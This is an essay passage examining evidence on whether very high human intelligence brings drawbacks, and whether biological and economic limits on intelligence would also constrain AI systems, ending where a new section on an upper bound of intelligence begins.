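Wealth is probably less closely linked to intelligence than income is, because it also depends on inheritance, spending and investment returns. If intelligence affected wealth only through income, and the correlation between income and wealth were 0.5, then Strenze's figure of 0.20 for intelligence and income would imply a correlation of 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10 between intelligence and wealth. The correlation would be higher if clever people also invested better or inherited more because their parents were clever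 and well paid, and lower if they spent more of what they earned.

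## Whether very intelligent people struggle in practical life

Many people believe that very clever people are bad at everyday life and tend to be lonely, anxious, poor at leading others and short of common sense. The link between IQ and income doesn't refute this, because very clever people are too rare to affect the correlation much. If everyone with an IQ above 135 had only average success, a correlation of 0.30 between IQ and success would fall to just 0.28.

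There are also reasons to expect very intelligent people to struggle. In the early twentieth century, the psychologist Leta Hollingworth studied children with IQs above 180 and found that they were often isolated because they had little in common with children their own age. She thought an IQ of about 125 to 155 was best for getting on with others. Scientific American's *Bad News for the Highly Intelligent* reported high rates of mental and physical disorders in a survey of Mensa, a society for people who score in the top 2% on an IQ test. IQ tests also don't measure social skill or good judgement, so a very high scorer could lack both.

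### Following clever children into adulthood

In 1921 the psychologist Lewis Terman began following about 1,500 gifted children, most of them Californians with IQs of at least 135. He wanted to disprove the belief that such children were sickly and odd. By middle age about two thirds had graduated from college, several times the rate for their generation. Terman reported that they had lower rates of death, mental illness and alcoholism than other people their age.

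But Terman's assistants mainly tested children whom teachers had nominated. A teacher could easily overlook a clever child who was withdrawn or disruptive, so the sample probably left out many of the people the stereotype describes. Most of the children were also white and from comfortable homes, and Terman helped some of them in their careers. Even so, a very high IQ did not guarantee a good career. Terman found that the most and least successful men in the group differed by only a few points in childhood IQ, but the successful men were more persistent and confident.

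Representative samples avoid the problem of nomination. Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) used four in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, with 48,558 Americans and Britons whom researchers had followed since as early as 1957. They looked for a point past which ability stops helping or does harm. For most outcomes in work, education, health and social life, people who had scored higher on ability tests in youth did better later. Nearly all of these relationships were close to linear, and the few curves were too slight to matter in practice. Correlations ranged from about 0.04 to 0.51, depending on the outcome.

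This is good evidence against the popular idea that IQ stops mattering at 120, because about 4,400 people in a sample of that size would score higher. But only about 65 would score above 145, and one or two above 160.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth covers this upper range. It has followed more than 5,000 gifted students since 1971, according to Vanderbilt University's *What can a 50 year study teach us about giftedness* (2022). At 12 or 13, they took the SAT, an American university entrance exam for students about five years older. Most would have got nearly everything right on ordinary school tests, but the SAT was hard enough to separate the very clever from the exceptional.

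*Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) reports on more than 2,300 people in the top 1% of ability, divided into quarters by SAT score. More than 25 years later, those in the top quarter were more likely than those in the bottom quarter to have a doctorate, a patent, a scientific or literary publication, or an income in the top 5%. The advantage remained when researchers compared people with similar degrees from similar universities. Lubinski and Benbow argue that earlier studies missed such differences because their tests were too easy, their samples too small, the achievements they counted too common, or their follow-ups too short.

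The study's surveys at about age 50 show how people in the top 1% compare with a separate group who scored in the top 0.01%, with estimated IQs of around 160 or more:

| Outcome at about age 50 | Top 1%, men | Top 0.01%, men | Top 1%, women | Top 0.01%, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate, including medicine and law | 33% | 51% | 25% | 60% |
| At least one refereed publication | 24% | 43% | 18% | 51% |
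| At least one patent | 7% | 19% | 3% | 6% |
| Senior or prestigious position | 13% | 20% | 7% | 20% |
| Median income of full-time workers | $150,000 | $176,000 | $101,000 | $148,000 |

The top 0.01% reported their incomes about five years later than the top 1%, and median incomes in the United States rose by about 10% over that time. After adjusting for this rise, the most gifted men earned only about 7% more than men in the top 1%. The most gifted women earned about a third more than women in the top 1%, but there were only 71 of them. Among men, extra ability at this level had much more effect on research and invention than on pay, possibly because many of the most gifted chose academic careers.

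These participants were not a random sample of gifted children either. They entered through talent searches, which probably favoured children with supportive schools and parents, and about three in ten of the most gifted group did not answer the survey at age 50. People whose lives had gone badly may have been less willing to reply. Such biases could hide some failures, but they are unlikely to explain why the most gifted did better than the less gifted participants, since the study recruited both groups in much the same way. Benbow and Lubinski (2026) announced in *Study Updates* that a new survey of the participants from the 1970s will start in January 2027.

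### Mental health and who joins Mensa

The best-known evidence that high intelligence harms mental health is the Mensa survey. Karpinski, Kinase Kolb and colleagues (2018), in *High intelligence*, asked 3,715 members of American Mensa about their health and compared the answers with national averages:

| Diagnosed condition | Mensa members | National average |
|---|---|---|
| Mood disorders, such as depression | 26.8% | 9.5% |
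| Anxiety disorders | 20.0% | 10.9% |
| Attention deficit disorders | 7.4% | 4.1% |
| Environmental allergies | 33.2% | 10.6% |
| Asthma | 15.4% | 7.4% |

One hypothesis is that highly intelligent people react more intensely to their surroundings. The resulting worry and stress could lead to mood disorders and disturb the immune system.

*High intelligence is not associated with a greater propensity for mental health disorders* (Williams, Peyre and colleagues, 2022) used data from the UK Biobank, a health study of some 500,000 British volunteers aged 40 to 69. It compared 16,137 people who scored at least two standard deviations above the British average, roughly an IQ of 130 or more, with 236,273 who scored within two standard deviations of it. The high scorers had 31% lower odds of general anxiety and 33% lower odds of post-traumatic stress disorder. The two groups did not differ significantly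 in depression or the other mental disorders. The high scorers had 13% higher odds of an allergy and nearly twice the odds of being short-sighted.

The studies differ mainly in how people came to take part. Biobank volunteers joined a health study that included short mental tests. Mensa members had taken an IQ test and then decided to join a society for people with high scores. Williams and colleagues point out that children often take IQ tests because a parent or teacher has noticed a problem. Lonely people may also join Mensa to find company. No more than about a quarter of the 20,000 members who had agreed to receive research surveys responded, and people with health problems may have been keener to answer questions about them.

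A calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 10% of 100,000 people with IQs above 130 are depressed, the same share as in the rest of the population. If 3% of the depressed and 1% of the others join a society, it will have 300 depressed members and 900 others. A quarter of its members will be depressed, even though intelligence has no effect on depression in this example.

Recruitment alone could turn the national rate of 9.5% into 26.8% only if people with a mood disorder were about 3.5 times as likely as others to end up in the survey. They might, for example, be 1.9 times as likely to join and then 1.9 times as likely to answer. Because that is a large difference, the way cases were counted may also have contributed. The national figure for depression covers episodes within a single year, while some members may have listed a diagnosis from long ago.

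*Bright, but allergic and neurotic?* (2022), a survey of about 600 Mensa members in five European countries, also found high rates of depression and anxiety, but not of asthma or allergies. Members in the top 1% of intelligence reported no more conditions than those in the top 2%. If high intelligence itself caused illness, the top 1% would probably be somewhat worse off, though the two groups are close in intelligence. According to the paper, the high rates may be due to the kind of people who join Mensa.

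The Biobank has weaknesses too. Its volunteers are healthier than the general population, and it includes too few people with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or autism to study those conditions properly. The high scorers had also suffered less abuse and stress in childhood, which may explain part of their better mental health. Other evidence on depression is mixed. Clearer Thinking, a website that publishes psychological research, describes a 2016 study of 5,793 people in which those who had scored higher as children reported fewer mental health problems as adults but were slightly more likely to have been diagnosed with depression by the age of 50. That may be because they were more likely to see a doctor.

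Some people think that gifted people suffer from the demands of success rather than from intelligence itself. *Wrecked by Success?* tested this in 1,826 gifted people by comparing those who had exceptional careers with those who were equally gifted but had more ordinary ones. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the researchers concluded that success does not inevitably cause serious harm.

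### Leaders who are too clever for their group

In 1985 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed that a leader can be too clever for a group. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) tested a version of his theory in which the leader's intelligence is *z* standard deviations above the group's average. *Φ*(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution below *z*, and *φ*(*z*) is the height of the curve at *z*.

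1. People accept a leader who is cleverer than they are, but they can't follow one who is more than about one standard deviation cleverer. The share of the group that the leader can win over is therefore *Φ*(*z*) − *Φ*(*z* − 1).
2. People who are cleverer than the leader can find fault with the leader's ideas. Their share is 1 − *Φ*(*z*).
3. The leader's influence is the first share minus the second, or 2*Φ*(*z*) − *Φ*(*z* − 1) − 1. It is greatest when 2*φ*(*z*) = *φ*(*z* − 1), which gives *z* = 0.5 + ln 2, or about 1.2.

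In a group with an average IQ of 106, the best IQ for a leader is therefore about 124:

| Leader's IQ | Share the leader can win over | Share who can find fault | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 106 | 34% | 50% | −16 points |
| 124 | 31% | 12% | +19 points |
| 136 | 14% | 2% | +11 points |
| 151 | 2% | 0.1% | +2 points |

Even in this theory, a leader 45 IQ points above the group has more influence than one of average intelligence for the group.

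To test the prediction, Antonakis and colleagues collected ratings of 379 middle managers from their subordinates, peers and bosses. They had IQ scores for 171 of the managers. Ratings for effective leadership rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell, and this pattern was statistically significant for eight of the ten kinds they measured. They had also expected the cleverest managers to get higher ratings for bad leadership, such as avoiding decisions, but found no such effect.

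The fall in ratings above an IQ of 120 is less certain than the rise below it. The managers' average IQ was 111, with a standard deviation of about 12, so only about 14 of the 171 would have scored above 128. The researchers also fitted a curve that must fall as steeply after its peak as it rises before it. Such a curve could have shown a decline even if ratings had only levelled off.

A manager whom colleagues find hard to follow may still make good decisions. This fits Strenze's finding that intelligence predicts a leader's results better than it predicts the leader's popularity. Antonakis and colleagues make the same distinction, and cite a correlation of 0.55 between estimates of American presidents' intelligence and historians' ratings of their performance. This is weak evidence, because a president's success may make him look more intelligent in hindsight.

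### How hiring creates the stereotype

The managers' employers had already selected them, and selection can make clever people seem socially inept even when they aren't. Imagine 1,000 applicants for a job, of whom 20% are clever and 20% are socially skilled, with no relation between the two. The employer hires everyone who has at least one of these strengths:

| Applicants | Socially skilled | Not socially skilled |
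|---|---|---|
| Clever | 40 hired | 160 hired |
| Not clever | 160 hired | 640 rejected |

Clever applicants were as likely to be socially skilled as the other applicants, but the firm rejected everyone who was neither clever nor socially skilled. As a result, among the 360 people hired, only 20% of the clever ones are socially skilled, compared with 100% of the others. Anyone who works there will notice that the clever staff tend to be awkward.

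Real employers weigh strengths against each other less crudely, but the effect remains. If cleverness and social skill had a correlation of 0.2 among applicants, and a firm hired the 10% with the highest combined scores, the correlation among its staff would be about −0.6. The cleverer staff would tend strongly to be less socially skilled, even though the cleverer applicants tended to be slightly more so.

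The same thing can happen wherever people get in for one strength or another, including universities, laboratories and circles of friends. It could also have affected the ratings of managers. A company may promote one person for being brilliant and another for being good with people, and colleagues will then rate the brilliant one lower. Representative samples like those Brown and colleagues used avoid this problem because people didn't have to be clever or charming to be included.

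### Intelligence without good judgement

Intelligent people with good social skills can still be foolish. The psychologist Keith Stanovich argues that IQ tests measure how well people reason when told to, but not whether they reason well unprompted. He distinguishes intelligence from rationality, which he defines as holding beliefs that fit the evidence and acting in ways that serve one's goals. A clever person can fail at either by trusting a first impression or never looking for opposing evidence.

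Stanovich and his colleague Richard West showed this by testing students for bias towards their own side. They told some American students that a certain German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in other cars, and asked whether the United States should ban it. About three quarters said yes. Other students read the same statistic about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and only about half thought that Germany should ban it. The gap was about as large among students with high SAT scores as among those with lower ones.

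The participants were all university students, so we can't tell from the experiment how the bias varies over the full range of intelligence. Higher scorers do better on many other tests of rational thinking, such as problems in probability and logic. When Stanovich and his colleagues later built a general test of rationality, scores on it correlated strongly with intelligence. So clever people are more rational on average, but they are almost as prone as others to judge their own side more kindly.

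Robert Sternberg went further and proposed that practical intelligence is a separate ability. He and his colleagues measured it by describing problems at work, such as how to handle a difficult colleague, and comparing people's answers with those of experts. They reported that the scores were largely unrelated to IQ and predicted success at work about as well as IQ did. In a study in rural Kenya, children who knew more about herbal medicines even did worse on vocabulary tests. Sternberg's explanation was that some families prepared their children for village life and others for school.

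In 2003 Linda Gottfredson argued that this evidence was far too thin. It came from a few studies, many of them of students or managers, whose IQs vary less than those of the general population. That would make practical intelligence look more independent of IQ than it is. She also cited the many studies in which general intelligence predicts performance in practical jobs and everyday tasks. Sternberg replied that she had misrepresented his work and ignored studies that supported it.

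Gottfredson's criticism is convincing against the claim that practical intelligence is a separate general ability. Research has found that scores on similar tests of judgement at work are moderately related to IQ and slightly improve predictions based on it. Practical knowledge is still useful, and someone with a high IQ may not have acquired it. But the disagreement is about whether practical skill is independent of IQ, and even if it were, very clever people would on average be as practical as everyone else. The Kenyan result is an exception, probably because of how the children spent their time.

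So the claim that very intelligent people generally struggle is wrong, at least for adults. But a leader who is much cleverer than the group may be less popular, though perhaps no less effective. High intelligence does little to correct bias towards one's own side, and it is associated with slightly more allergies. Hollingworth may also have been right that children with extremely high IQs are often lonely among classmates of their own age. She studied only a dozen children with IQs above 180, and studies of careers in middle age do not test her observation.

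## Which biological limits carry over to machines

High intelligence mostly helps the people who have it, so the human average may be no higher because the drawbacks of more would have outweighed the benefits for our ancestors. Whether machines face the same drawbacks depends on what they were. The difficulty of fitting a larger head through the birth canal doesn't apply to a data centre, but the time signals take to cross a larger brain might have an equivalent there.

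Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, devised a test that helps to sort these limits. They wrote it for drugs and other ways of improving healthy people. Anyone who proposes such an improvement should explain why we have not already evolved to have it, and they accept three kinds of answer:

- The costs have changed. A trait that needed too much food for a hunter-gatherer may be affordable today.
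- We want something different. Selection favoured traits that left more surviving offspring, while people also value things like mathematics.
- Evolution could not get there. Cells can't make fast silicon chips, for example. A population can also be stuck where every small change makes it worse off, or it may have run out of time.

If none of these answers fits, Bostrom and Sandberg advise suspecting a hidden drawback. They add that it isn't enough to show that evolution lacked one method, because it might have reached the same result another way. So the lack of silicon chips doesn't explain why people aren't cleverer, though it does explain why no animal thinks at the speed of a computer.

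### Energy, birth, childhood and mutation

A larger brain had to draw its energy from a growing child or a nursing mother, which could be fatal when food was scarce. A machine's owner buys electricity, and can buy more as long as the work is worth more than the bill. A participant in the LessWrong forum discussion *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* pointed out that even if a machine used 1,000 times as much power as a brain, its electricity would cost less than a minimum-wage worker. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so such a machine would use 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

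The limit that birth places on head size does not apply to machines, because a company can make a machine larger by adding chips. Bostrom and Sandberg note that caesareans have already weakened this limit for people.

Our ancestors could have evolved longer childhoods to give the brain more time to grow, but Bostrom and Sandberg point out that this was far riskier for them than it would be now. Each child also has to learn almost everything from the beginning. A machine's equivalent of childhood is its training, which is expensive, but the developer pays for it only once. If training costs $1 billion and the resulting system is used in ten million copies, the training cost per copy is $100.

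Machines don't have to accumulate harmful mutations, because computers can copy a trained network exactly and check the copy. Engineers still make mistakes that end up in every copy, but they can go back to an earlier version.

### Signal delay and noise

Chips obey the same physics as neurons, so delay and noise carry over to machines, although the speeds are very different. The table's figures for the power and computing capacity of data centres come from *Trends in AI*, which the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026. The speeds come from Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the physical limits of brains and computers.

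| | Human brain | Largest AI data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Power | about 20 watts | nearly 1 gigawatt |
| Size | about 1.4 litres | chips equal to as many as 1.5 million H100s |
| Fastest signals | 100 metres a second | about 150,000 kilometres a second |
| Fastest cycle | about 1,000 a second | about 1 billion a second |
| Distance a signal covers in one cycle | 10 centimetres | 15 centimetres |

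Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that many AI companies bought in 2023. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. A gigawatt would power 50 million human brains.

A data centre a kilometre across is much worse connected than a brain, relative to how fast its parts work. Its signals travel about a million times faster than a brain's, but its chips' cycles are also about a million times shorter. A brain is so small that its fastest signals can cross it in one or two cycles, while a signal needs about 6,700 cycles to cross the data centre.

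Signal delay matters when many chips train one network, because they have to keep exchanging results and may have to wait for one another. Suppose that training takes a million steps, each with 200 exchanges that have to happen one after another. The signals' round trips add a total of 44 minutes within a one-kilometre site, but 31 days between two sites 1,000 kilometres apart. If engineers rearrange the work so that distant sites exchange results only once per step, the delay falls to under four hours. These figures leave out the time needed to send the data itself, which can be much longer. Delay therefore limits how engineers can divide up a training run, but it doesn't limit its size.

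Noise affects both transistors and thin axons, because heat can disturb a signal that only a few charged particles carry. Cannell estimates that chips made in 2021 used 10 to 100 times the minimum energy for reliable switching, so chip makers had some room left to shrink their parts. Unlike evolution, they can also compensate by building more parts when they can't shrink them further.

### Copying, running in parallel and retesting

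A surgeon's skill is lost when she dies unless she has taught it to others, who need years to learn it. Once a network has learned a skill, its owner can copy the network to any number of suitable computers. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the chips produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of copies of today's most capable models, or billions of copies of cheaper ones. These copies could easily work more hours than all American knowledge workers combined.

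Working more hours does not guarantee good work. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six leading models real tasks from its own staff, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (*Our latest work*). Naam (2026) doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains in ability (*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*).

Adding chips also doesn't automatically make one mind think faster. Cannell estimates that a brain-sized network would need about 1,000 chips from 2021 just to hold it in memory. Those chips could run about 1,000 copies of it at roughly human speed. A million chips arranged the same way would run a million copies at the same speed.

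Machines also improve differently from populations. Bostrom and Sandberg calculate that a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% takes 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread from one person in 10,000 to half the population. A mutation that raises fitness by 10% still takes 2,300 years. Engineers can put an improvement into every copy of a machine at the next update. They can give the old and new versions the same test and keep the better one. They can also accept a temporarily worse version on the way to a better design, whereas selection tends to remove the intermediate stages.

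### Money, chips, electricity and data

Machines have their own limits, and most of them are financial. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and another $0.9 billion a year to run. At that rate, the machine that uses 20 kilowatts would need $760,000 of buildings and equipment. Spread over five years of constant use, that is about $17 an hour, compared with $2 for running costs. Electricity for such a machine is cheap, but the whole machine would cost more per hour than a minimum-wage worker in most places.

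Li and Bye estimated in October 2026 that AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on chips and data centres. According to Epoch AI, the developer Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

The computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. If costs kept rising at that rate, a $1 billion training run would become a $43 billion one in three years. Epoch AI expects the trends to last until 2030, but spending on training can't grow faster than the economy forever.

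AI developers may run short of chips before they run short of money. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The largest training runs are growing faster than that, so they must take a rising share of all chips or last longer. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Li and Bye identify fast memory as the bottleneck in chip production.

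Supplying electricity also takes time. The largest data centres use about as much power as a million American homes, and one that uses a gigawatt takes about two years to build. World power production is a more distant limit. Cannell puts it at under 5 terawatts, enough for 250 million machines that each use 20 kilowatts.

Training data is scarce in a different way, because developers can't buy text that nobody has written. Cannell estimates that a person takes in about 10 billion words in a lifetime, while GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, was trained on about 100 billion. Extrapolating from models of that time, he expected a model to need 10 to 100 trillion words to match people, although better-chosen text could reduce this.

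In games, machines can produce their own data. DeepMind's AlphaZero seems to have needed about four million games of Go against itself to match a human champion, about 100 times as many as a professional plays in ten years. This estimate uses Cannell's training figures of 100,000 updates of about 4,000 positions each, and his rate of 100 positions per game. Cannell himself gives a total of about 40,000 games, which doesn't match those figures. Machines can't replace missing data this way where a computer can't check the result as easily, such as in running a company.

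### The falling cost of a given level of ability

Although the largest training runs keep getting more expensive, any given level of ability quickly gets cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) identified the cheapest model to reach a given score on each of five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

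The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, by about 75-fold a year, and slows to about 5-fold a year after two years. Companies may charge a premium at first and lower it once competitors catch up, so prices can fall faster than the real cost. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which the yearly fall ranged from 10-fold to 1,000-fold, and another that found 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and only 3.2-fold on another.

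Whatever the exact rate, machines are becoming more energy-efficient, while a human brain needs about as much energy today as it did 50,000 years ago. If the brain stopped growing because a larger one would need too much energy, machines could grow past that limit as their efficiency improves. How much they would gain depends on whether the benefits of greater size level off.

### Cannell's case that the brain is near the limit

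Cannell argues that the brain's energy efficiency is within about a factor of ten of the physical limit for its kind of computation, and that machines will reach the human level only when chips have little room left to improve. He was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that the brain uses about a million times more energy than physics requires. If Yudkowsky is right, hardware could still improve a million-fold after machines match people.

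His calculation starts from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy a computer must give off as heat when it erases one bit. At room temperature, this is about 0.02 electronvolts.

1. At that minimum, a bit would be wrong almost half the time. Reducing errors to 1% takes about 0.1 electronvolts, and the reliability of a modern computer takes about 1.
2. Sending a bit along a wire costs about this much for every nanometre of wire. For all the wiring in the brain, that comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt.
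3. A synapse does more than pass on a pulse. It multiplies the signal by a stored strength, which Cannell thinks takes about 100,000 charged particles if the result is to be precise enough. For all the brain's synapses, this adds another 0.1 to 1 watt.
4. The total is at most about 2 watts, compared with the 10 watts that Cannell assumes the brain uses.

In his view, the brain is slow because speed would take too much energy. A computer as efficient as the brain but 1,000 times faster would need 10 kilowatts, and one a million times faster would need 10 megawatts. The brain instead uses its energy for a huge memory in which every connection does its own calculations, so it doesn't have to move stored values around as today's chips do.

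Cannell has also argued that the brain is already too large for the data one lifetime supplies. He relies on the "Chinchilla" rule, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022. They found that, for a fixed amount of computing, a language model does best when trained on about 20 words or parts of words for each adjustable number in the network. Cannell estimates that a brain has about 200 trillion synapses and that a lifetime contains about 10 billion moments of experience, each lasting a fifth of a second. If a synapse corresponds to an adjustable number and a moment to a word, a person would need 400,000 times as much experience as a lifetime provides to meet the rule. On this view, a larger brain would add little because a person does not live long enough to train it.

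### Replies to Cannell

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* objects that physics requires a computer to lose only the 0.02 electronvolts, even for a very reliable bit. A suitable machine could recover and reuse the rest of the energy. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers would then need less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 by Cannell's method, and there would be no minimum energy for moving a bit.

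Cannell answers that such "reversible" computers may never be practical and that he meant only conventional ones. He has agreed that he should say so more consistently. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020) reports that Riedel, a physicist, also thinks it very unlikely that the brain computes near Landauer's limit. Its *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) reports that Wolpert expects the same of signals along axons. The critics are right about the ultimate limit, but that doesn't refute Cannell's estimate for conventional chips.

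Nobody knows how much of what synapses do is necessary for thought, which is a harder problem for Cannell. In the LessWrong discussion, one critic noted that a single pulse releases about 10,000 molecules at a synapse, all of which the cell must later pump back. Cannell replied that a synapse also stores and adjusts its strength, which takes many particles. Another participant accepted that simulating every synapse might take about 10 watts, but said a different method of thinking might need far fewer operations. Cannell considers this unlikely because artificial networks and brains have arrived at similar solutions, especially in vision. The similarity is some evidence, but it is weakened because engineers partly modelled the networks on brains.

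The argument about a lifetime's data is weaker. A moment of seeing contains far more information than a word, so the comparison with Chinchilla could be wrong by a large factor. Cannell himself estimates that a person takes in about as many bits in a lifetime as the synapses can store, which suggests that the brain is about the right size. The Chinchilla rule also shows only that more data would be a better use of the same computing power, not that a larger network would perform no better. Even if one lifetime is too short to train a larger brain, developers can train a machine on the combined experience of millions of people and copies of the machine.

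### Efficiency per watt and total capability

Even if Cannell is right that no ordinary chip will ever do much more per watt than a brain, a machine can use far more watts. A comment on *Brain Efficiency* compares birds with planes. Birds fly very far on each calorie, but a plane gets from New York to London much sooner because jet fuel is easy to buy.

A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains. If it does a hundredth as much computing per watt as a brain, it still matches 500,000 brains, and at a thousandth it matches 50,000. The computer that would think a million times faster than a brain is also more plausible at this scale. Its ten megawatts would destroy anything the size of a head, but that is only 1% of a gigawatt. Its parts would have to be further apart to stay cool, which would lengthen the wires and raise the energy needed.

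Cannell largely accepts this point. He expects early machines to use about a kilowatt per copy, 100 times his figure for the brain, and writes that this hardly matters because human workers cost so much more than the energy they use. He thinks that with enough knowledge of how brains learn, developers could train a brain-sized network in about a month for around $1 million. He mainly argues against the idea that a machine could suddenly make itself vastly more efficient on the same hardware. Efficiency matters more for robots, which have to carry their own power supply.

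### Abilities that evolution did not select for

Cannell claims that the brain is efficient at tasks that mattered to our ancestors, such as seeing. He writes that there is quite a strong case that it is inefficient at tasks like multiplying large numbers. Bostrom and Sandberg report that hunter-gatherers seem to have needed to count only to five or ten, and writing is too recent for the brain to have adapted to it fully. Human ability in physics or programming is mostly a by-product of selection for other things. Even if evolution reached the best possible brain for a forager, we could infer little from that about how good a physicist could be.

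Natural selection could also hold back abilities that were useful at the time, such as inventiveness, if neighbours could copy the results. But a company can profit from an inventive machine whether or not the machine benefits.

Human evolution is a better guide to abilities that selection improved for millions of years, such as sight and movement. It may also reveal trade-offs that come from a task rather than the body, such as when to leave one problem for another. A faster machine would reach the best moment to switch sooner, but it would still do worse if it switched at another time.

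## Whether the rewards of intelligence level off for machines

Machines can outgrow most of the limits on brains, but they would gain little from it if extra intelligence stopped being useful. The three main arguments that it will are that thinking achieves little without physical work, that intelligence may have an upper bound that clever people already approach, and that chance decides much of what people try to predict. AI results from 2025 and 2026 provide a first test of these arguments.

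More intelligence can mean a better mind or more copies of the same one. Adding copies could keep bringing rewards even if the rewards of better minds level off.

### Thinking and physical work

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into work that people can do entirely on a computer and work that needs a physical presence, which includes skilled jobs such as surgery and classroom teaching. Intelligence helps people make the best use of hands, trucks and machines, but once a fleet of trucks runs as well as it can, more intelligence won't help it carry more freight.

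Their formula is *Y* = (*τ*·*P*^*ρ* + (1 − *τ*)·*I*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*). *Y* is output, *P* is physical work, *I* is intelligence, *τ* is the weight on physical work, and *ρ* sets how easily physical work and intelligence can replace each other. With *τ* at 0.5 and *ρ* at −1, the formula becomes *Y* = 1/(0.5/*P* + 0.5/*I*).

If *P* and *I* are both 1, output is 1. Doubling *I* while *P* stays at 1 raises output to 1.33, and raising *I* to 10 brings it to 1.82. Output never reaches 2, because 0.5/*P* stays at 0.5 however large *I* becomes.

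The result changes if thinking can replace physical work more easily. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which here is 1/(1 − *ρ*). The table keeps *P* at 1 and *τ* at 0.5:

| Intelligence, *I* | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 0.6 | Output, elasticity 1 | Output, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.36 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2.11 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
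| 100 | 1.98 | 2.64 | 10 | 30.3 |
| Upper limit | 2 | 2.83 | none | none |

Output has an upper limit only if the elasticity is below 1. But the four columns barely differ when intelligence doubles, so AI's early effects on the economy can't show which column is right.

Kording and Marinescu use an elasticity of 0.6 in their main calculation. Nobody has measured the elasticity between thinking and physical work, so they took the figure from studies of how easily machinery replaces labour in American factories. The levelling off therefore follows from an assumption, though a reasonable one.

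The limit also depends on the amount of physical work, *P*. If *P* doubles, the limit in the first column rises from 2 to 4. AI could double *P* by designing better robots and factories, but probably slowly. The average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, and the decline is slowing.

Their evidence from people is weaker than the formula. They cite Terman's study, which turned away two future Nobel laureates because their scores were too low. They also cite the Swedish data on top earners, but larger Finnish and Norwegian registers contradict it. Finally, they note that research productivity has been falling by 8% to 10% a year. That may only mean the easy discoveries are gone, in which case cleverer researchers could be worth more than before.

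### Bottlenecks in research

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies similar reasoning to science. Suppose that AI becomes infinitely good at some research tasks and can't help with the rest, which take up a share *s* of the budget. In his main example, progress becomes 1/*s*² times as fast. One factor of 1/*s* comes from no longer having to wait for the tasks AI does, and the other from spending the whole budget on the tasks that remain. If machines now account for a third of research spending, the results are:

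| Tasks that AI does infinitely well | Share of spending on other tasks, *s* | Progress multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Half of what machines do now | 5/6 | 1.44 |
| Everything machines do now | 2/3 | 2.25 |
| The same, plus 25% of what people do | 1/2 | 4 |
| The same, plus 90% of what people do | 1/15 | 225 |

Making AI better at the tasks it already does helps much less than extending it to new ones. Jones expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and modest ones in drug development and particle physics, which depend on experiments.

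The strength of the bottlenecks is uncertain. The main estimate comes from a study of hundreds of fields that compared teams of people, not machines. But Jones gives a good example of a bottleneck from economics, his own field. A computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

Jones took the idea of marginal returns to intelligence from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), lists what can hold back even a very intelligent machine:

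- Cells, animals and people respond at their own speed, so experiments take time.
- Some data don't exist. Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead.
- Laws, habits and institutions change slowly.
- Physical laws are fixed.

He still expects high returns in biology. He estimates that major discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, come about once a year and drive more than half of the field's progress, and that many more talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could also have been made earlier. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but no one turned it into a general gene-editing tool for another 25 years.

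Amodei's company sells AI, and people who make several discoveries may just have better laboratories. The delay with CRISPR is stronger evidence, because the missing step was an idea. He also argues that bottlenecks ease with time, since an intelligent machine can help build a larger particle accelerator or find a way to replace animal experiments with tests on cells. If he is right, a model that assumes a fixed amount of physical work is more accurate for the next few years than for the next few decades.

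### An upper bound on intelligence

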